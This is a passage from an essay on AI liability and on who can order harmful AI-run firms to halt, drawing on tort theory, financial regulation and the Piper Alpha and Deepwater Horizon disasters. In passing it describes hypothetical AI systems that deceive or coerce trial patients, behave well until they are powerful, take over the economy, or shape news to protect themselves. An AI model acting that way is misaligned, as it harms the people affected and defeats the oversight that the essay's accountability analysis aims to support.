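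An agency can fail to act even when it has the power to do so. In Flint, Michigan, a change in the city's water supply in 2014 contaminated the drinking water with lead. The US Environmental Protection Agency may issue emergency orders when contamination threatens people's health, but only if state and local authorities have not acted to protect them, so federal officials must in effect first check whether the job is someone else's. The agency's inspector general found in 2016 that the regional office had enough information and authority to issue an order in June 2015, but the agency did not issue one until January 2016. Regional staff had believed that the state's actions barred them from stepping in, while the state was slow to make the city treat the water.

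Before 2008, no agency had the job of keeping the American financial system as a whole stable. Several agencies supervised different kinds of bank, the Securities and Exchange Commission covered securities firms, another commission covered futures, and the states covered insurance. Supervision of the insurer AIG was split. State regulators oversaw its insurance companies, and the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency for savings banks, oversaw the parent company because AIG owned a savings bank. Another part of AIG had sold protection against losses on mortgage investments, and a 2000 law had exempted most such contracts from regulation. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had to lend AIG up to $85bn.

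A missing mandate was only part of the problem. The majority on the official inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, concluded in 2011 that regulators had not used the powers they had. Their main example was the Federal Reserve, which could have set stricter standards for mortgage lending but did not. Giving someone responsibility for the whole system might not have helped if that person had been just as reluctant to act.

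Congress responded in 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council, whose job is to spot threats to the whole financial system. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its ten voting members include the heads of the main financial agencies. It can place a large company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. It did this to four companies, including AIG and MetLife, but MetLife overturned the decision in court in 2016, and by October 2018 the council had released the other three.

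The same law gives the Federal Reserve something close to a power to halt. If a very large financial company poses a grave threat to financial stability, the Federal Reserve can order it to end some of its activities, but only if two-thirds of the council agree. This resembles the rule that requires two signatures, so if a dangerous company carries on, the Federal Reserve and the council can each say that the other might have refused. The council is still an improvement, because someone now has to look for dangers that cross the agencies' boundaries. Nobody has that duty for the production web.

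### Halting by mistake is easier to blame

Even officials with enough power and a broad enough mandate to order a halt would have to think about their own careers. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. He described eight ways to avoid blame, including keeping a painful choice off the agenda, passing it to someone else, and spreading the blame by having everyone decide together. In another, which he called "stop me before I kill again", politicians limit their own freedom to make choices they would regret. AI executives who ask for a law that binds them are doing something similar.

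In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood analysed blame as the perception that someone has suffered an avoidable harm, combined with the perception that a particular person is responsible for it. Officials can try to escape blame by arguing about the facts, arranging the organisation chart so that responsibility falls elsewhere, or avoiding any activity that might attract it.

An official who orders nine firms to halt is easy to blame, because the shortages start on a known date and her signature is on the order. If the danger was real, the halt prevents it, and the public sees only empty shelves. If she does nothing, she is one of many who did nothing. In the fast version of Critch's story, a halt would look even worse, because nearly everyone reads news that the programs have selected to make themselves look good.

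As a rough model, suppose an official cares only about blame. She gets one unit of blame for a halt that the public thinks was needless. If nobody stops a disaster, the officials who could have stopped it split five units equally. If she halts a real danger, there is a 50% chance that the public accepts she was right and she gets no blame. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real and *n* is the number of officials, halting brings her 1 − *p*/2 units on average and waiting brings 5*p*/*n*, so she will halt only if *p* is greater than 1 / (5/*n* + 1/2).

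| Officials who share the blame for inaction | How likely the danger must be before one of them halts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 12 | She never halts, even if she is certain |

Leaving disruption aside, society benefits from halting nine firms once the danger is more than 15% likely. An official with sole responsibility would act at close to that probability. Twelve officials who share responsibility would not, even though a disaster brings five times as much blame as a mistaken halt. Even if better evidence meant the public always recognised a justified halt, each of the twelve would still wait until she was about 71% sure of the danger.

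The numbers are invented, and real officials care about more than blame. The calculation also assumes that the public divides blame neatly, but sometimes it blames only one person. Still, the direction of the result fits what Weaver and Hood describe. The calculation also shows a drawback of naming one official that isn't in the table. If the public would blame her heavily enough for a disaster, she would start to halt harmless firms.

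### Experts hold both developers and governments responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts from 37 countries rated how responsible seven kinds of actor should be for dealing with 24 kinds of AI risk, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Its three rounds ran between September and November 2025, before the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. The median rating was 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose AI across nearly all the risks, and for governments, regulators and standards bodies across most of them. Members of the public affected by AI, whom the experts thought among the most vulnerable, got 2 or 3.

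One expert thought governments bore even more responsibility than companies, since it "ultimately falls on them to protect the public". Another saw developers as the best place to intervene, much as social media platforms are for misinformation. The experts could rate two actors as primarily responsible for the same risk, so they did not have to choose between them.

Saeri and colleagues warn that although sharing responsibility can provide several layers of protection, it can also create an "accountability sink", where no one ends up responsible. They add that competition may weaken both leading actors at once, because a developer that takes precautions falls behind its rivals, which tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules.

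The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had volunteered and may worry more than their colleagues. About four-fifths came from Europe or North America. Shareholders were not among the seven actors they rated. The most important limitation for the question of who should order a halt, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they asked about responsibility as a whole, without separating who could act, who should act and whose action would make the difference. The category "governance actors" also covers everyone from a head of government to a committee that writes technical standards, so a water inspector could agree with every rating and still be right that none of them was about her.

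## Whether liability would make someone stop

Liability could work even if nobody had the job of halting the network. If each firm had to pay for the damage it did, some boards would halt to save money. The freight firm's directors would not need a wider mandate or any concern for the river.

### Paying for care and paying for activity

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of the theory and surveys it in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). A firm spends *x* on care, and the more it spends, the lower the chance *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

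Suppose one of the freight firm's depots might leak fuel and do $100m of damage.

| Spending on care | Chance of a leak | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10m | $10m |
| $2m | 3% | $3m | $5m |
| $6m | 2% | $2m | $8m |

Spending $2m on care is best. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. The freight firm would bear all the costs in the last column, so it would spend $2m. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the courts require. If they require $2m of care, the freight firm also spends $2m, and it owes nothing even if the depot leaks.

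Negligence and strict liability have different effects on how many depots the firm opens. Under negligence, a depot that costs society $5m costs the firm only $2m, so the firm will open it if it earns $4m. Under strict liability, the firm bears the full $5m, so it won't open that depot.

Negligence is a poor tool for bringing about a halt, because halting is a decision about how much to do rather than how carefully to do it. The freight firm may drive carefully and obey every rule, and the river still dries up because twelve such firms are operating. But Shavell notes that negligence is the usual rule, and that courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to add advanced AI to that group, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* he compares developing it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger.

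### The freight firm's sum

If courts hold all twelve firms strictly liable in equal shares, each owes $10bn of the $120bn. That is more than the $2bn the freight firm gains by continuing, so it halts. Halting alone prevents none of the harm, but it frees the firm from paying its share, so the manager doesn't have to guess whether eight other firms will halt too.

This depends on courts using something like the NESS test. Under the ordinary test of causation, none of the twelve firms caused the harm, so nobody would owe anything.

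Victims also have to sue and win. If a claim against the freight firm has a one in ten chance of succeeding, the firm's expected cost is $1bn and it continues. It would halt only if the claim's chance of success were above 20%. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) identified the chance of escaping a suit as one reason liability fails to reduce risk enough.

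The one-in-ten case is less hopeless than it looks, because each remaining firm's share grows as others leave. The next table assumes that a firm owes nothing more once it halts.

| Firms still running | Share of each if the claim succeeds | Expected cost at one in ten | Does halting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $10bn | $1bn | No |
| 8 | $15bn | $1.5bn | No |
| 6 | $20bn | $2bn | It makes no difference |
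| 5 | $24bn | $2.4bn | Yes |
| 4 | $30bn | $3bn | Yes |
| 3 | $0, because the harm has ended | $0 | No |

At these odds, no firm has a reason to halt first. But if seven firms have already halted, two more will follow, which ends the harm. A firm that then restarted would be the fourth one running, and would expect to pay $3bn for a gain of $2bn. So liability could keep firms from restarting even if it is too weak to make them halt.

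### Firms that own too little

A firm is judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay the damages it could owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000. An electric company with $100m might similarly build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

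Suppose the freight firm owns $1.5bn and pays its $2bn gain to shareholders each year as dividends. Even if it is certain to lose in court, it loses only the $1.5bn, because limited liability protects the shareholders' other money, so the owners still gain by carrying on. If the firm still held the $2bn when the court ruled, the victims could claim that too, and the owners would have done better to halt. Courts can sometimes reverse payments that a company made to cheat its creditors, but a dividend from years earlier is harder to recover.

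The next table shows the firm's expected cost when all twelve are running. Halting pays only where the figure is above $2bn.

| What the firm owns | Claim succeeds one time in ten | Claim succeeds half the time | Claim certain to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5bn | $0.15bn | $0.75bn | $1.5bn |
| $5bn | $0.5bn | $2.5bn | $5bn |
| $10bn or more | $1bn | $5bn | $10bn |

Firms can also choose to own little. When the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 in effect removed the dollar limits on liability for spills, shippers and cargo owners quickly began rearranging their affairs to reduce their exposure. The Wall Street Journal reported that at least one international oil company was transferring title to some of its oil. An AI-run freight firm could easily own little, since it can rent its lorries, warehouses and computers.

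Poverty weakens strict liability more than it weakens negligence. If the owner of the leaking depot has only $25m, taking no care under strict liability costs the owner $2.5m on average, which is a 10% chance of losing everything. Spending $2m on care brings the expected total to $2.75m, so the owner takes no care. Under negligence, the same $2m removes the liability altogether, so the owner spends it. Negligence is therefore better at making a poor firm careful, though strict liability is better at making a rich one stop.

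Poor firms don't solve this by buying insurance. If the man with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000, 70% of his premium would go toward damages he would never have had to pay.

### Legal tools for many defendants

Under joint and several liability, a long-established rule for harms with several defendants, a victim can collect the full amount from any one of the liable firms, which can then try to recover the others' shares. Suppose twelve firms together do $120bn of harm, and the freight firm owns $200bn while the other eleven own $1.5bn each. The other eleven can pay at most $16.5bn between them, so the freight firm might have to pay $103.5bn. It therefore has a strong reason to halt, and a reason when choosing partners to avoid those that could not pay their shares. But after it halts, the other eleven can go on doing $120bn of harm with only $16.5bn to pay for it.

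Market-share liability helps when victims cannot tell which company hurt them. In a 1980 case about DES, a drug that many companies sold to pregnant women, the California Supreme Court let the women's daughters claim from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. A farmer could similarly claim a twelfth of her loss from each firm, since each takes 10 million of the 120 million litres, but the shares of insolvent firms would go unpaid. The DES companies also sold much the same product, whereas a bank that lends to the network and a firm that pumps water contribute to the harm in different ways. American courts have rarely extended the rule to other products.

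Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Companies that use AI are in a similar position even without that doctrine. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that a leading summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so the freight firm cannot say that its system acted on its own. This mostly closes the responsibility gap inside a firm, but it doesn't make the firm answer for what the other eleven firms do.

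In many countries, nuclear law deals with the problem of many hands by making a plant's operator alone liable for an accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes the same approach for AI. The developers of the most advanced models would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses.

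Suppose channelling put the whole $120bn liability on the vendor whose management system runs in all twelve firms. The vendor could avoid that liability by paying nine boards slightly more than $2bn each to halt, about $18bn in total. Channelling would give one company a reason to arrange the halt, which nobody else has. This would work only if the vendor's assets and the limit on its liability both exceeded $18bn. Antitrust lawyers might also object to the payments. Because only the vendor would be liable, the twelve firms would lose any reason of their own to stop.

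Compulsory insurance is the usual answer to judgment-proof firms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes premiums as a way to bring expected losses forward and spread them over time, and cites studies of environmental damage in which compulsory cover improved outcomes. If the freight firm were certain to be held liable, an insurer would want about $10bn to cover it. The firm owns $1.5bn, so it could not pay the premium and could not legally operate. But if claims succeed one time in ten, the premium is about $1bn and the firm keeps running. Insurance makes up for the firm's lack of assets, but it doesn't make victims' claims more likely to succeed.

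An insurer that covered all twelve firms would bear the whole loss and have access to every firm's records. If operating uninsured were illegal, it could bring about a halt by refusing to renew nine policies. Trout expects insurers to monitor their clients and even lobby for stricter regulation. But in Shavell's model, insurance makes firms less careful when the insurer cannot check how they behave.

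No insurer could pay $120bn. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that experts at a panel in Washington in October said AI risks are hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. Many claims could therefore arrive at once. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that the government should be the insurer of last resort and charge companies according to their risk. A finance ministry would then have a reason to watch the river, because it would expect to pay if the river ran dry.

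### Weil's punitive damages

Weil worries most about harm so large that no company or insurer could pay for it. He points out in Noema that once an accident is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether it gets any bigger. He wants courts to collect for such disasters in advance by adding punitive damages to smaller cases that a company can afford.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them, and they fall ill and sue. The system's makers had misjudged it, and the same misjudgement might have led to something much worse. If training and using the system had created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil would make the company pay a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy. If a court valued eight billion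 lives at $10m each, the company would owe $80bn.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for one victim's share:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm for which nobody could be compensated, judged by what the company knew or should have known when it acted. *C*ₚ is the victim's own loss, and *C*ₜ is all the compensable harm the company expected to cause. In the last fraction, *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster, and *E*ₐ is the average for all such injuries. If precautions that halve the injury reduce the risk of disaster by 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2.

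In the twelve-firm example, suppose the freight firm's share of the harm nobody can pay for is $10bn, and the damage to wells in the first year is $50m. A farmer who lost $1m of that would get 2% of the $10bn, or $200m, if precautions for her well are about average. The firm would face this bill while most of the river was still there, which is much better than waiting for the full $120bn.

It would also be about 200 times the farmer's own loss. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages much above nine times a victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* lists this kind of constitutional problem among its objections. It adds that the smaller harms that accompany a catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and that punitive damages would give companies a "very oblique and noisy signal" about what to fix.

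Weil concedes that companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the disaster any less likely. He would limit punitive damages to cases where the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. To apply this limit, courts would have to estimate how a precaution affects the large risk, which AI researchers cannot yet measure well. The estimate is easier for the river, because pumping less water prevents both the first dry well and the later ones. Punitive damages might suit the slow harms of a production web better than the sudden disasters for which Weil designed them, as long as a court is willing to blame the freight firm for a share of what twelve firms did.

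His full framework, which he was due to present in a talk at Harvard College (2026), also includes strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

### Making AI-run companies liable themselves

The vendors, owners and users of an AI system may all be unable to prevent what it does, however much a court fines them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that in such cases courts should be able to penalise the AI. The paper compares the AI to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Wal-Mart should pay if it could have prevented the killings, but often it could not have known, so the law also needs to be able to punish the employee, the one person who could easily have stopped.

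It is hard to decide which AI to penalise, because a single assistant may create seventeen copies of itself, consult another company's model and hand some of the work to cheap programs that no longer exist a day later. Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which identifiable people own and AI systems run. It can hold property, sign contracts and go to court. It acts only through a digital certificate, and the AI that holds the certificate can pass on narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. The A-corp is bound by whatever a program does with the certificate and cannot claim that a junior program exceeded its powers.

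Arbel and colleagues think liability would give AI systems a reason to behave. Whatever its goals, an AI needs money and computing power to achieve them, and damages would take these away. An AI manager would therefore check the programs it gave power to, and badly run A-corps would go bankrupt. Since companies might prefer to stay anonymous, the law would have to require registration, and banks and other businesses would have to check certificates as they now check customers' identities.

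They answer three objections:

- **AI systems feel no fear or pain, so penalties won't deter them.** Arbel and colleagues reply that a system only has to pursue goals for the loss of resources to affect what it does.
- **A system might behave well until it is powerful enough not to.** Owning assets would help it get there. They reply that a registered company's assets are easier for a court to monitor and seize, that a lawful way to prosper makes rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would want to protect the legal order from which they profit.
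- **A-corps might gradually take over the economy.** They reply that the profits of automation will go somewhere anyway, that governments can tax and redistribute them, and that people will still be able to vote to keep AI out of critical sectors.

The last reply assumes that voters keep their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. A-corps would make it easier to sue a network of AI-run firms, because a farmer could look up who owned each one. But an A-corp that expected to pay $1bn in liability and gain $2bn would still carry on, and a well-run one would work this out faster than a human board. Arbel and colleagues also favour limited liability for the owners, at least at first, partly to encourage people to use the new form, so an A-corp with few assets could be as judgment-proof as any other company. They would tighten the rule if experience showed the need, and existing law lets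 courts hold some owners liable.

The Harvard researchers who compared AI systems to animals also suggest treating untraceable AI agents somewhat like corporations. According to Harvard Magazine, they would give agents digital "dog tags" listing their owner, permissions and capabilities, and keep dangerous agents without an owner away from anything important. Their mildest example is MyCity, a New York City chatbot that told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips and serve cheese nibbled by a rat. The city clearly owned the chatbot and could correct it. For harm by agents that nobody owns, the researchers propose government compensation funds or insurance pools financed by the industry.

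A fund would help the farmers, but it could make a halt less likely. If the twelve firms each paid $10bn into it whether or not they were still running, the freight firm would save nothing by halting. To work as a deterrent, the fund would have to charge firms according to what they were doing.

### The law in December 2026

Courts have had little trouble assigning liability when one company's AI harms one customer. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after his grandmother died, that he could claim the cheaper bereavement fare later. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$800, including interest and fees. The ruling does not bind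 other courts, but the law firm Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. If an AI system is too complex for a victim to prove that a defect caused the harm, a court may presume that it did, provided the victim shows that this is likely. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it.

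The directive would still do little for the farmers. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not damage to property used only for work. The freight system may also not be defective, since it found cheap contracts as its maker promised.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled part of this gap. It would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims that fall outside the product directive therefore depend on the law of each member state.

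The United States had no federal statute on liability for AI agents in early November, according to Dickinson Wright. Victims rely on older law, including negligence, consumer protection and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits hacking. That act generally requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack on Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the case and points out that it published a report, slowed its work and held back a model.

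Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a company that knowingly runs an AI agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused damage by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know what an agent could do and did not take reasonable precautions. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block offenders. Congress had not passed the bill as of 9 November, when Dickinson Wright's lawyers wrote about it.

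Hawley expects the threat of liability to make AI companies pay more attention to how they train their models, which is Shavell's argument. He also rejects the antitrust exemption that some of the companies want. The bill would therefore raise the cost of hacking without reducing the antitrust risk companies would face if they agreed on a halt. It would not apply to the river case, which involved no hacking.

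Other proposals are broader. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would make AI developers strictly liable, and would make a developer and a company using its system jointly and severally liable where both contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). A 2025 bill by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin would classify AI systems as products, and a House Democrat proposed a draft in October to make it easier to sue AI developers.

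Companies are shifting liability by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that the updated terms of one of the biggest AI providers make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A contract between the vendor and the freight firm cannot stop a farmer from suing the vendor, but it can leave the freight firm with the final bill. This reverses nuclear channelling, because the vendor could change the system in all twelve firms at once, but the terms pass the cost to twelve customers who can each switch off only their own copy. Blackburn's draft would make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable.

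### When nobody can sue in time

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) calls himself about as optimistic as anyone about liability for AI and thinks it should be the centre of AI policy. He still lists harms that liability cannot realistically reach, including structural harms and harms with very long chains of causes. The harm from a production web is of both kinds.

If the harm is spread evenly, each victim's $2,000 loss is less than a lawyer would charge to prove that twelve firms dried up a river. Victims can sometimes bring a class action, but they still have to show what each firm did. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, argue that the ordinary logs of AI agents are not good enough for this, because companies keep them for debugging and anyone accused can dispute them. Even when the logs are trusted, the best earlier methods for tracing a failure through them named the right agent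 only 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

Du and Chen's own system records signed messages between agents and then grades each participant's part in the outcome. When nine firms would have had to stop to end the harm, its formula would give each firm a grade of one-ninth. The system can also count a missing order to halt as a cause. But it finds a participant culpable only if she broke a recorded duty and the breach made a difference, so it would clear the freight manager, who had no duty to halt. It also assumes that agents affect one another only through recorded messages, so it would miss the twelve firms' effects on one another's customers through the river unless somebody recorded them.

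Liability is a weaker deterrent when harm is slow, even if victims are sure to win. A company that can earn 8% a year on its money needs to set aside less than $2bn today to pay $10bn in 21 years. If it takes that long for the wells to fail and the courts to rule, the freight firm would still profit by carrying on for its $2bn gain, and the managers who decided this may have retired by then. Making managers personally liable, as some countries have done with bankers, would help only if the claim arrived while they still had something to lose.

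The firms may also have done nothing unlawful. Each held a valid permit for its 10 million litres, and Critch's companies were making people richer. Strict liability could hold them responsible anyway, but only for activities that courts consider abnormally dangerous, and carrying freight does not obviously qualify.

Some harms happen too fast or too completely for anyone to collect damages. Weil's proposal for punitive damages only works if a smaller accident happens first, and he accepts that it will not work for risks that give no warning. If the first visible loss is an aquifer that can't refill, the farmers may win compensation and still have to leave. In Critch's story, the companies end up behind defended walls, where a court could not collect a fine.

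Weil notes that companies may move to countries with weaker rules and that courts have trouble collecting from foreign firms with no assets nearby, both of which matter for a network that crosses borders. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments. He also notes that governments are often immune from suits and that officials respond more to politics than to damages. Liability would therefore have little effect if a state owned some of the twelve firms.

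Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between suing after a harm and regulating before it: who knows more about the danger, whether those responsible can pay, whether anyone will sue them, and what each system costs to run. Firms usually know their own risks better than an official does, which favours liability. In the river example, no firm knows the total, but an official could learn it by collecting twelve meter readings, so this consideration favours regulation.

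Besides awarding damages, a court can order a defendant to stop. Such an order works even on a firm that owns nothing, and nobody has to put a price on the river. A court with authority over all twelve firms could in principle order nine of them to halt, but only after somebody had brought the case and proved it. State attorneys general can sometimes do this for the public, as Florida's is trying to do with OpenAI. He has asked a court to bar the company from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", and has also sued its chief executive, Sam Altman.

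## How named people with power to stop have performed in other industries

Some industries give particular people the power to stop dangerous work without waiting for a court order, and official inquiries have looked closely at whether and how those people used it. Most of the inquiries followed disasters, so we can learn more from them about how such powers fail than about how often they work.

### The platforms that kept pumping

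Britain has had a named person in charge of every offshore oil installation since the 1970s. In 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem collapsed in the North Sea, killing 13 people. The inquiry called for each rig to have an "unquestioned authority", like the master of a ship, and a 1971 act required every installation to have a registered offshore installation manager.

Piper Alpha, an oil platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen, shared an oil pipeline to Orkney with two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore. Gas lines connected it to both of them and to a third platform, MCP-01. On 6 July 1988, workers apparently restarted a pump without knowing that its safety valve was missing, and fuel leaked out and exploded.

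| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 22:00 | First explosion on Piper Alpha |
| Shortly before 22:20 | The managers of Tartan and Claymore learn of the explosion and fire |
| About 22:20 | The gas line from Tartan bursts |
| About 22:40 | Tartan begins to shut down its oil |
| About 22:50 | The gas line to MCP-01 bursts |
| About 23:00 | Claymore begins to shut down its oil |
| About 23:20 | The gas line to Claymore bursts |

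The Piper Alpha disaster killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers. Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, explain that oil from the neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, made the fire worse. A valve on Piper's export line seems not to have closed tightly, so their oil flowed back towards the burning platform. It flooded one floor, spilled onto the floor below and burned around the gas pipes until they burst. Emptying the gas lines sooner would almost certainly not have helped, because they held too much gas, but stopping the oil probably would have.

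Both managers could have stopped oil production on their own platforms, but they waited for orders from the company offices in Aberdeen. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* describes crews who could see the fire but did not feel empowered to stop production without an instruction from shore. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, had a strong impression that the senior staff on both platforms were unprepared for this kind of emergency. Macleod and Richardson attribute the delay to lost communications, since the first explosions had cut Piper off from its neighbours. The managers therefore knew little about what was happening, but this doesn't explain why they kept pumping while they waited to learn more.

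Occidental ran Claymore and Piper Alpha, the platform that caught fire, and Texaco ran Tartan. Claymore took longer than Tartan to stop its oil, about 55 minutes after the first explosion according to the Lloyd's Market Association (2025), so sharing an operator with Piper Alpha did not make Claymore's manager act faster.

Occidental had also shown that it was reluctant to stop production. A worker named Rae, whose account the National Academies published, said that the company usually shut Piper Alpha for three to six weeks in summer to test its safety valves, but did not consider doing so in 1988 because demand for oil and the platform's cash flow were too high. A manager on Claymore might reasonably have wondered whether the company would approve of his halting production because of a fire he could not ask anyone about.

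The delay mattered because there was so little time. Macleod and Richardson think Piper Alpha was doomed once the first gas line burst, only minutes after the managers learned of the fire. An immediate halt might not have saved the platform, but it would have reduced the fuel feeding the fire while men were still trying to escape. To have a good chance of saving the platform, the managers would have needed to decide in advance to stop the oil from the other platforms if one caught fire.

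Cullen recommended that operators have a procedure for shutting down production when an emergency breaks out on a connected installation and continued production could make it worse. He also wanted companies to choose installation managers partly for their ability to command, and to give them regular practice in emergency decisions. The government accepted his recommendations immediately, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1990). Safety oversight moved from the energy department to the Health and Safety Executive because some people saw a conflict of interest in one department overseeing both production and safety, according to Energy Voice.

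### A right that everyone on the rig had

On the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling the Macondo well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, all the workers had the right to stop a job they thought unsafe. On 20 April 2010, none of the 126 people on board stopped the work before gas from the well reached the rig and exploded. The explosion killed 11 of them and started the worst offshore oil spill in American history.

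*Deepwater Horizon Oil Report Fingers BP's Safety Lapses* (Coles, 2011) describes a report by the US offshore regulator that put most of the blame for the Deepwater Horizon disaster on BP. The official findings in gCaptain's *CSB Animation Details Deepwater Horizon Blowout* also criticise the crew for not stopping work after a series of warnings, and officers on the bridge for not telling the engine room to begin an emergency shutdown after 20 gas alarms at the highest level.

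According to the presidential commission on the spill, the crew tested that evening whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. They released the pressure in the drill pipe, which should have stayed at zero, but it kept rising again, eventually to 1,400 pounds per square inch. A second pipe showed no flow, and one of the senior drillers attributed the difference to what he called the "bladder effect". BP's two supervisors on the rig accepted the test as a success. The commission found that neither the regulator's rules nor the industry's written guidance set out how to run or interpret the test.

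The failed test is a better explanation than the bystander effect for why nobody stopped the work. People use a right to stop unsafe work when they think the work is unsafe, and the people best placed to judge had persuaded themselves that it was safe. The bystander effect may still have played some part, since each worker had 125 colleagues with the same right.

Some workers may also have been afraid to speak up. Transocean, which owned the rig, had commissioned a survey of the crew a few weeks earlier. The reviewers thought the rig fairly strong on safety overall, but 46% of those surveyed believed some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

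A different problem appeared after the explosions, when the crew needed to disconnect the rig from the well. According to the US Coast Guard's inquiry, the installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the captain was in charge in an emergency. Authority did not pass to the captain straight away, and he asked the installation manager's permission to use the emergency disconnect system. When a crew member did activate it, it failed to release the rig, so the confusion probably didn't change the outcome, though it could have on a rig with working equipment.

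Since 2013, US rules have required offshore operators to let every worker stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Operators must also identify one person on each installation who has "ultimate work authority". Giving one person the final decision addresses the Coast Guard's point about command.

A rule that gives every worker a duty to stop dangerous work may expose workers to blame, because a company can fault anyone who didn't stop it and so make that worker a moral crumple zone. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) discusses the stop-work rule's effect on workers' own liability in its criticism of the new provisions on worker participation. It also objects that the provisions do not provide for safety representatives elected by workers or require contractors to take part. American prosecutors charged BP's two supervisors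 at Macondo with manslaughter. They dropped those charges in 2015, and one of the men pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence while a jury acquitted the other.

In 2016 the board also warned that a "culture of minimal regulatory compliance" persisted in the Gulf, as ISHN's *CSB* (2016) reported. A company can easily comply with a stop-work rule on paper by printing it on a card and giving one to everybody.

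### Cutting off some customers to save the grid

Operators can protect an overloaded power grid by deliberately cutting off some customers, which they call shedding load. If they wait too long, lines and power stations disconnect automatically, one after another. On 14 August 2003, a failure of this kind that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

A joint US-Canadian task force traced the August 2003 blackout to FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. Early that afternoon, the alarm system in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working. The company's computer staff found that servers had failed but did not make sure the operators knew their alarms were not working. Over the next hour and a half, three major lines sagged into trees and shut down. Other companies phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators did not put them together in time.

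The task force thought that by 15:46, when FirstEnergy and its neighbours were beginning to understand the danger, only dropping at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout. Even that may have been too late. Nobody tried it, and about 20 minutes later the failure began to spread out of control. The blackout eventually removed 61,800 megawatts, about 41 times as much as that cut would have.

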